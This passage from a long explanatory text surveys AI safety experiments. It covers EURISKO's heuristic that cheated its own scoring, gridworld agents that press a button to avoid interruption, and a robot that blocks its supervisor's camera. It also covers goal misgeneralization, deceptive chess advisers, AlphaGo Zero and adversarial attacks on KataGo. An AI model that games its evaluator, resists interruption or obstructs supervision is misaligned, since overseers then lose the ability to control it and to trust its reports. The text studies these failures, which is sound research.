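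For safety research, H59 matters more than the tournament. If Lenat described it accurately, this one example shows that a program can find a way to cheat its own scoring system without anyone intending it to, and how this can happen. The same thing could happen in any system that can write to the records its evaluator reads. The example does not show how often to expect such rules. Lenat reported that in 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts and found 11 valuable new heuristics, but he did not count the heuristics that exploited the scoring system. He was also likely to notice and retell the strangest ones.

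With working code, researchers could try to measure this by running EURISKO many times without the protected layer, overnight and unattended, with different random choices each time, and counting how often a rule like H59 reaches a high Worth. They could then repeat the runs with the layer in place. If cheating rules still appeared, researchers could see from the code which records those rules changed.

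## Controlled experiments in toy worlds

Lenat kept removing heuristics from EURISKO by hand, so nobody knows how the program would have behaved without him. A controlled experiment needs a world small enough that researchers can run it many times and change one thing at a time. Safety researchers have often used gridworlds, in which an agent occupies one cell of a small board and moves up, down, left or right at each step. Other cells may hold walls, objects or a goal.

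*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight such problems, each on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust their behaviour to get more of it. Reaching the goal typically earns 50 points and ends the run, and every step subtracts 1 point.

Each world also has a performance function, a second score that measures what the designers want and that the agent never receives. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, lists a reward of 45 points for the quickest route and 43 for the longer one. The performance function subtracts 10 points for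 a box in a corner, so it gives the quickest route 35 points and the longer one 43.

If the researchers put the 10-point penalty into the reward, the agent would learn to avoid that corner, but the experiment would not show how it treats damage its designers forgot to mention. Leike and colleagues call a world a specification problem if the two scores differ, and a robustness problem if they match but something makes a high score hard to reach.

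### Whisky and gold

One of the robustness problems concerns self-modification. In a room six cells wide and three high, an agent can collect a gold coin worth 50 points. On the way it can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky, but this raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random to try things out, from 0.2 to 0.9. If random moves are equally likely to go in all four directions, the agent moves as intended 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 per cent of the time when sober and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5 per cent of the time when drunk.

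Leike and colleagues compared two ways of learning. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each move, they shift this estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new state, and γ again discounts later rewards. Q-learning takes the maximum over all possible next actions a′, while in Sarsa a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. Sarsa is called "on-policy" because it learns how well the agent's actual behaviour works, whereas the "off-policy" Q-learning learns how well the best behaviour would work if the agent could follow it.

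Suppose, using invented numbers, that the route through the whisky takes 5 steps and the detour around it takes 7, but a drunk agent takes 40 steps on average to reach the gold. Ignoring the discount and the sober agent's random moves, Q-learning values the whisky route at 5 + 50 − 5 = 50 and the detour at 50 − 7 = 43, so the agent drinks the whisky. Its average score is then 5 + 50 − 40 = 15. Sarsa takes the detour because its value estimates account for the drunk agent's stumbling.

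Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of a Q-learning program with a neural network, for a million steps in each of 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. With its usual Q-learning rule, Rainbow drank the whisky. When they replaced this rule with Sarsa, it learned to walk around the flask. They could not test a third algorithm, A2C, because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

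Q-learning's mistake resembles that of the ignorant agent in the 2016 theorems on goal change, which also expects to keep its present policy. However, the result depends on how many real moves Rainbow adds up rewards from before it uses its own estimate. Rainbow normally uses several, but Leike and colleagues reduced this to one because with three the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

Off-policy learning is safer in another of the gridworlds, where the agent passes through a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of holding it there until the run ends. A button on a longer route disables this interruption, and the designers want the agent to leave the button alone. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press it, while Rainbow with Q-learning was indifferent to interruptions. An off-policy learner calculates the value of the corridor as if it could always carry on, so the interruptions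 do not lower its estimate. Ignoring future lapses in this way makes the agent easier to interrupt here, although it does harm in the whisky world.

Drinking the whisky is a very limited form of self-modification that changes one number governing the agent's behaviour. The agent keeps its goal and learning rule, builds no successor and gets worse at its task. It also cannot know in advance what the flask does, whereas the 2016 theorems assume that an agent knows the effect of every change.

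It is debatable whether whisky and gold involves self-modification. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a smaller version in which the agent's exploration rate stays the same, but after it drinks the whisky, the environment replaces 90 per cent of its chosen moves with random ones. This could just as well represent a robot with a faulty steering cable. Whisky and gold tests whether an agent allows for its own future unreliability, whatever the cause.

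Researchers have since put language models into these worlds. They have to choose names carefully, because a language model's training data includes a lot of text about whisky. The 2026 study of danger signals describes the flask to the model only as an "item" worth 5 points and does not mention its effect.

### A robot that blocks the camera

Unlike the whisky agent, which harms only itself, the robot in Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *A toy model of the control problem* can evade its supervisor. The robot moves around a 5-by-7 grid with six blocks and a hole. The designers want it to push exactly one block into the hole, but each further block increases its expected reward. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the run when it detects a block going in. The robot can push one block in front of the camera to obstruct its view, then push several others into the hole.

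*AI Risk Demos* describes a browser version in which a Q-learning agent finds this strategy by trial and error after perhaps 100,000 attempts. A program that plans ahead can find it without ever having tried it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a block in the hole earns 10 points and a move costs 1. The robot can push in one block openly in 5 moves, which earns 5 points. Alternatively, it can spend 6 moves blocking the camera and then 7 moves on each of k blocks, which earns

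10k − (6 + 7k) = 3k − 6.

For three blocks this is 3 points, which is less than the open plan earns, and for four blocks it is 6 points, which is more. Four blocks take 34 moves, so a planner that looks 33 moves ahead does what its designers want, but one that looks 34 moves ahead blocks the camera.

In this calculation, the planner finds only that a run lasts longer if a block stands in a certain cell. Nothing in it represents deceit or the camera's purpose. Armstrong later programmed a version small enough to calculate the value of every action in every position. In *Toy model of the AI control problem*, the values for the most efficient plan are correct once the calculation reaches a depth of 32, and the table of values is complete at 45.

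"AI Risk Demos" concludes that watching an agent is not enough to show that it is safe, since a planner may have behaved well only because its search was too short or its model of the world left out the supervisor. This matters especially for self-improvement. A robot that only lengthened its search from 33 moves to 34 would start blocking the camera, even though its goal had not changed. Value stability would not prevent this, because the goal was slightly wrong from the start and the shorter search had hidden the error.

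### Does the designer build in the result?

A sceptic can object that the robot blocks the camera because Armstrong wrote rules that reward it for doing so. Small changes to the rules remove the effect. One commenter suggested ending the run whenever something obstructs the camera's view. Another recalled trying to make an earlier demonstration behave deceptively and finding that the best move under its rules was what the humans wanted.

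The objection is correct about the camera and the box in the corner. Once a designer sets one reward at 45 and the other at 43, any agent that learns well will choose the 45. Leike and colleagues say they expected such failures because the algorithms have no mechanism for avoiding them. The failures therefore give no information about how often real systems will behave this way.

Armstrong's grid still shows that a program whose only task is to push blocks can have a reason to interfere with its supervision. Leike and colleagues also defend the fairness of judging an agent by a score it cannot see. They expect real designers to leave things out of the reward too, and they want agents that do what the reward was meant to encourage. They add that an agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, since doing so earns more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

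The worlds are more informative for testing remedies, because a proposed remedy may fail. But someone could still tune an algorithm to the few worlds in the collection. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, call this "safety by overfitting" and try to prevent it with a richer world.

SafeLife takes its physics from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or travel across the board. The agent can add and remove living cells. It earns 3 points for each one it creates in a blue target area and 1 point for each red one it removes. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but the agent can accidentally destroy them by changing nearby cells, sometimes through a chain reaction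 that starts several cells away.

A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot memorise them. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run each level with and without the agent and compare where the green cells end up. A cell that has moved a distance d scores tanh(d/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and about 0.96 for ten, and a lost cell scores 1. They average over 1,000 later states of the board so that a pattern that would have changed anyway does not count as damage.

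Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents that completed their tasks well but caused large side effects. A simple penalty for changing the board made the agents safe only in limited cases. The researchers decided that green cells should matter and that the reward should ignore them. But they did not add a separate reward for damage, whereas the box world in effect rewards damage by making the damaging route shorter. An agent may leave a level after completing half of its task, so a careful agent could have skipped the parts that would endanger green cells, but training did not produce one.

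### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

In the toy worlds described so far, the agent does what its reward encourages. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learned to pursue something else even though their reward was correct. Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin for 10 points. A program generates new levels, so the agent has to learn to play rather than memorise a route.

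During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided the monsters and jumped the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one its designers meant.

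An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and an agent trained in the usual way did only 3.63 points better. The study suggests that this small advantage may come only from getting stuck less often and avoiding monsters. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59 per cent would seem to show that the agent usually pursues the coin.

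Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. For the path τ that a policy takes, they compared p_agt(τ), the probability that a goal-directed agent would take it, with p_dev(τ), the probability that an arbitrary rule with no goal would. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but p_agt is larger than p_dev. In a small gridworld, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation is impractical for a game as large as CoinRun, so they relied on further tests there.

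One of these experiments produced an unplanned result. Its training method combines an actor, which chooses moves, with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In 950 images from the game, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, the agent would have stayed at the wall, but it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so inspecting the critic would have given the wrong answer about the agent's goal.

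More varied training helps, but tasks differ in how much variety they need. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until training placed the cheese across quite a large region.

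Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in another maze, which had no favoured location, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The researchers had built in the ambiguity between colour and shape, but the agent's preference for colour came from the learning process. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this design to 12 objects, made from three colours and four shapes.

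*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a training method intended to prevent goal misgeneralization, and scored agents on both the true goal and the unintended one. Agents that did badly on the true goal still did well on the unintended one, so incompetence does not explain their failure.

The CoinRun agent never modifies itself, but a system that trains its own successor could have the same problem, as in Salib's paper-clip example. Giving the successor the same reward is enough only if the training situations distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes. The chest-and-key experiment Salib cites comes from the same study by Langosco and colleagues as the CoinRun experiment.

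### What a student network inherits

A successor can also acquire a trait that nobody tried to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to that trait. Their simplest example uses small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this example 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

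Each network takes a 28-by-28-pixel image, passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units and produces 13 numbers. Ten of these stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no meaning. The experiment has three steps.

1. A teacher and a student start with identical random weights.
2. The teacher learns to recognise digits from 50,000 labelled images, using only its ten digit outputs.
3. The student learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It receives no digits and no labels.

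The student then recognised real digits with an average accuracy of 55 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. The student's training changes the hidden layers on which all 13 outputs depend, although it does not train the digit outputs directly.

To explain the effect, let g_d be the gradient for matching the teacher's meaningless outputs, meaning the direction in which the student's error on that task rises fastest. Let g_t be the same for reading digits. In the simplest form of training, the student takes a small step of size α against g_d, which changes its error on digits by approximately

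−α (g_t · g_d).

If the product g_t · g_d is positive, the student gets slightly better at digits by accident. Cloud and colleagues had a theory for a single step from the shared starting weights, and Kitkana and Arora measured the product over a whole training run. It was positive on 78 per cent of steps, but the two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. This small overlap added up over roughly 300 steps.

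They then removed the overlap by subtracting from g_d the part that pointed along g_t whenever the product was positive. For example, if g_t is (1, 0) and g_d is (0.0075, 1), the student uses (0, 1) instead of g_d. The student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the overlap causes the effect. A gentler method, which discourages the student from moving far from its starting behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49 per cent. The subtraction worked better, but it requires labelled examples of the trait, which designers will not have for a trait they do not know about.

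The experiment could easily have found nothing, since neither its design nor common sense guaranteed that the student would beat 10 per cent. Its main limitation is that the student and teacher shared a starting point. The theory covers only students whose initial weights are close enough to the teacher's, so it applies to a successor that begins as a copy of its predecessor but not to one with an entirely new design.

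The digit networks show that a trait can pass through unrelated outputs, but the mechanism may not be the same in larger models. In the language-model version, a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this by a constant shift in the model's internal activity. In the same paper, a digit student that could learn only such shifts stayed near 10 per cent accuracy, so the two effects seem to work differently. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the language-model effect to LoRA, a method of adjusting a large model by training a small number of added weights.

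### Chess advisers who may be lying

A program that builds a stronger successor, and the people who supervise it, may have to act on advice they cannot fully check. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this problem with oracles, AI systems that can only exchange messages. A weak chess player receives advice from an oracle that plays far better. The oracle's goal may be for the player to win or to lose, and the player knows only the probability of each.

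Miller and colleagues would first train programs to fill every role, including the player and an opponent that knows nothing of the oracles. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice and could then keep it or switch, which would show whether the advice had any influence. The researchers would vary the probability that the oracle is friendly and look for the threshold below which the player does best to ignore its advice. A threshold of 40 per cent would be a worse sign for the use of powerful oracles than one of 20 per cent.

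Following an oracle does not always show skill in judging advice, because a player can be right to follow an oracle that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of N doors, and the player may open one. The oracle is friendly with probability p. A friendly oracle names the right door, and a hostile one names a wrong door. Following the advice wins with probability p. Choosing at random among the other doors wins with probability (1 − p)/(N − 1), which is smaller whenever p is greater than 1/N. With ten doors, the player should therefore follow an oracle that is 85 per cent likely to be hostile. A player in a hopeless chess position is in a similar situation, so Miller and colleagues would track the player's own estimate of its chances.

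Whether an oracle can earn trust depends on what a hostile one would give up to imitate it. In a game where the player opens two doors in turn, there might be a great prize behind one door and a small prize behind another. A friendly oracle can then prove itself by revealing the great prize first, because a hostile one would never give that away just to withhold the small one. But suppose a third door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will then also reveal the great prize first to gain the player's trust, so doing this no longer proves that an oracle is friendly.

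*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a similar set-up, tried in 2023 with human advisers in place of programs. The player, Alex, had three advisers, one honest and two dishonest, and did not know which was which. Zane, the honest adviser, put Alex's rating at very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600 and the computer opponent's at 1200 to 1300. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 850 would expect to score about 1/(1 + 10^((1250 − 850)/400)) = 9 per cent against an opponent rated 1250.

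Alex won, but afterwards thought it 70 per cent likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers, and found it easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. His caution also hurt his play when Zane recommended a strong sacrifice and he rejected it because it looked suspicious.

The liar whom Alex trusted had planned to give good advice first and betray him later, as in the game with the trap, but the computer played so badly that the game was decided before the liar had a chance. At one point the liar invented a danger to Alex's queen to steer him away from what seemed the best move. Later analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game.

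Other trials went worse for the person receiving advice. In a second game, a newcomer to chess ran short of time, accepted a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, and lost. The honest adviser had called the capture a horrible blunder. In a puzzle version, a reader questioned two written advisers at length, became 75 per cent confident in the deceptive one and chose its losing move.

The organiser ran only two games, and their results differed, but two are too few to show why, especially since the newcomer was also confused about chess notation. The advisers were amateurs, far weaker than the oracles Miller and colleagues had in mind. Finding the threshold that the proposal set out to measure would take many games at each probability of a friendly adviser.

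## Game players that became superhuman through self-play

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program played Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. It began with random moves and learned only from games against itself, without relying on features that people had listed, as Samuel's checkers program had. Within three days it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. People soon drew conclusions from it about much more general systems.

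### How the network learns from its own search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single neural network. For any position s, the network produces a probability P(s, a) for each move a, and an estimate v of who will win. A tree search then looks ahead with the network's help. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, each of which follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before, where the network supplies a new estimate. At each step along the way, the search picks the move with the highest value of

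Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(all visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average estimate for the positions the move has led to so far, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and only two moves, A and B, matter. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and after 100 visits the search has tried A 90 times and B 10 times. The second term is then 0.7 × 10/91 ≈ 0.08 for A and 0.3 × 10/11 ≈ 0.27 for B. The search will try B next unless A's Q is at least about 0.2 higher than B's.

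Each move's final share of visits, written π, is usually a much better guide to good play than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to bring its guess closer to π.

1. The program plays against itself, searching before every move. For each position it stores π and the eventual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
2. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities p closer to π and its estimate v closer to z.
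3. The adjusted network guides the search in later games, which makes the search stronger and gives the network something better to copy.

The adjustment reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages large weights θ. If the search in the example finally gives A 400 visits and B 1,200, then π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The middle term is 0.99 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.56 if the network copied the search exactly. The network would then prefer B without searching at all.

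This loss also requires v to match the real winner, which the network cannot choose. A program therefore could not satisfy it by measuring something irrelevant, as Samuel had found was possible with his method.

After every 1,000 training steps, a separate evaluator played the new network against the best one so far in 400 games. If the new network won more than 55 per cent of them, it took over generating the training games. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck only about 2 per cent of the time.

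### Training times and results

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days it had played 4.9 million games against itself. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and tested it against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero overtook the leading chess engine Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than 2, and AlphaGo Lee after 8. Each of the final matches lasted 100 games.

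| Program | Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Go | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Go | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero | Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used a lot of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips, so the 4 hours of chess training would have taken a single chip more than two years.

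DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and came to prefer some that nobody had known. Human beginners learn "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. A program can be very strong and still have gaps in its knowledge where no human player would expect them.

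### Which parts improve

In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, only the network's weights improve. The rules, the scoring of a finished game, the search procedure, the network design and the learning rule stay as the programmers wrote them. People tuned the search settings, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. Both systems therefore belong to the mildest grade of self-improvement, parameter tuning, although they have millions of weights and Samuel's formula had only 16.

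The process is recursive in a limited sense. Better weights produce a stronger search, which produces better training data, but the learning rule never improves. AlphaZero omitted the 400-game test and trained one network continually. The loss replaced the evaluator, scoring each small change to the weights.

Nothing the program learns can change its goal, just as Samuel's piece-advantage term was fixed. Its success is therefore no evidence that a system able to rewrite its goal would leave it unchanged.

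People made the improvements that a higher-grade program, one that rewrote its own procedure, would have had to find itself. Silver and colleagues compared networks on fixed training data and found that a newer type of network added more than 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games.

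### What the speed shows

In a debate years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had argued that AI might advance very suddenly, an event he called "foom". His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, expected slower progress spread across many organisations, because he thought a capable system would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts.

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger as a result, with a simpler design than its predecessors. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating professionals to being far stronger than any of them. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to drive such jumps, but concluded that they could happen without it. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo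 is not a general AI.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has long had simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he thought one more tool was little evidence about whether broad ability would also turn out to be simple.

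Yudkowsky was right on the narrower claim that a simple program can surpass the best human players quickly and without their help, and AlphaZero soon repeated this in two more games. Extending the claim to other fields is harder, because the rules of Go gave the program a perfect simulator. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing five a day almost 2,700 years. A program cannot gain experience this quickly where each trial requires a patient, a factory or a growing season.

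AlphaZero's training method was also general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

People disagreed about how surprising the progress was. Yudkowsky lost money betting against it, but shortly before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on two prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In the forum thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one commenter concluded, contrary to Yudkowsky, that AI research is more incremental and predictable than people had thought, and that a sudden leap by somebody working in a garage is probably not the main danger.

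Later events supported parts of both positions. Hanson had doubted that a fairly simple design and a lot of computing power would be enough to produce broad abilities, but language models gained them that way. His estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. But the language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor the language models gained their abilities by redesigning themselves, so they are weak evidence about how fast recursive self-improvement would be.

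### Christiano's reading: amplify, then imitate

Two days after Yudkowsky posted his argument, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The paper treats the same loop as a possible way to make a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning it still tries to do what people want.

In his version, the tree search is one example of "amplification", a slow process that calls a weak system many times to get a better answer than the system could give in one call. Training then teaches the system to produce the better answer directly, and the next round of amplification starts from the improved system. Outside Go, a system asked whether a town can afford a bridge might ask copies of itself separate questions about construction costs, traffic and the town's budget. It would then combine the answers and learn to give the combined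 answer in one step.

A reinforcement learner needs a reward that captures what people want, and nobody knows how to write one for most tasks. Christiano's scheme would replace the reward with a requirement that each step preserve alignment. If the first system is aligned, and neither amplification nor training spoils this, every later system will be aligned too. He did not think tree search itself met the requirement. A search that pursued some simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but letting a system "think longer" might.

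In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the idea on algorithmic problems and found that a system could learn complex behaviour by combining solutions to easier subproblems. They describe their method as closely related to AlphaGo Zero's but without an external reward function, a difference that limits what AlphaGo Zero can show about the method. One commenter pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense than amplification in general.

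Yudkowsky made the same point with an imaginary Go network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. A second network could learn to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, then run for another 200, and so on. If the original network stops improving after a while, repeating this will not help, because there is no outside measure of whether the new networks are playing better. Christiano replied that people who think for longer do eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

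Yudkowsky also objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. People who follow instructions for shuffling symbols could together run a program whose purpose none of them understands. Christiano accepted this, but said amplification works only if it adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation of that kind.

The training step can also fail, since a network may match its teacher on every training example and still behave differently on other inputs, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that repeated amplification and imitation can greatly increase skill, but it does not test whether the loop preserves a goal, because the rules of Go supplied the goal again in every game.

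### A weak player that beats KataGo

A fixed win condition also does not guarantee that the program has learned to beat every opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for strategies to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by self-play. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

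Three changes to the usual method made this work. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not imitate KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

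They repeated the attack against this corrected version and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often one move before. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

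Looking further ahead helps KataGo only a little against the adversary. Go programs measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulations for each move. With 600 visits, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096. KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 84 per cent.

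The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Without further training, it also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

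### Why self-play left the flaw in place

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so Wang and colleagues had reason to expect KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. Real self-play falls short because a program learns only from the positions its games produce, and its opponent has the same weaknesses. If neither side recognises the danger to a ring, neither learns to attack one, and their games don't produce the positions that would correct the network's judgement.

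The usual tests are also likely to miss this weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ring appears in one self-play game in 100,000. A 400-game match between a new network and its predecessor would then have only a 0.4 per cent chance of including one, and both networks would probably misjudge it. Samuel's matches between Alpha and Beta had the same limitation.

Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Giving each player a single rating cannot represent all three results. A self-improving program could therefore raise its rating for years and still be vulnerable to an attack that a beginner can understand.

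KataGo's developer suggested instead that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, might have learned to judge groups by a local rule that failed on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players, but an adversary exploiting rings still beat it in 78 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, though their experiment does not rule out a problem with deep learning in general.

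### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against a 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo that had received much more of this training. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to find a new attack and then trained KataGo to resist it. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

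| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
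| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A crowded ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It plays as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as a direct input, so missing information does not explain the mistake.

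The other attacks vary the shape or surroundings of the ring in ways that make little difference to a human defender. KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. The defences still stopped attacks that KataGo had trained against and increased the computing power needed to find new ones. The long ring almost never worked once KataGo searched more. But in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could train against.

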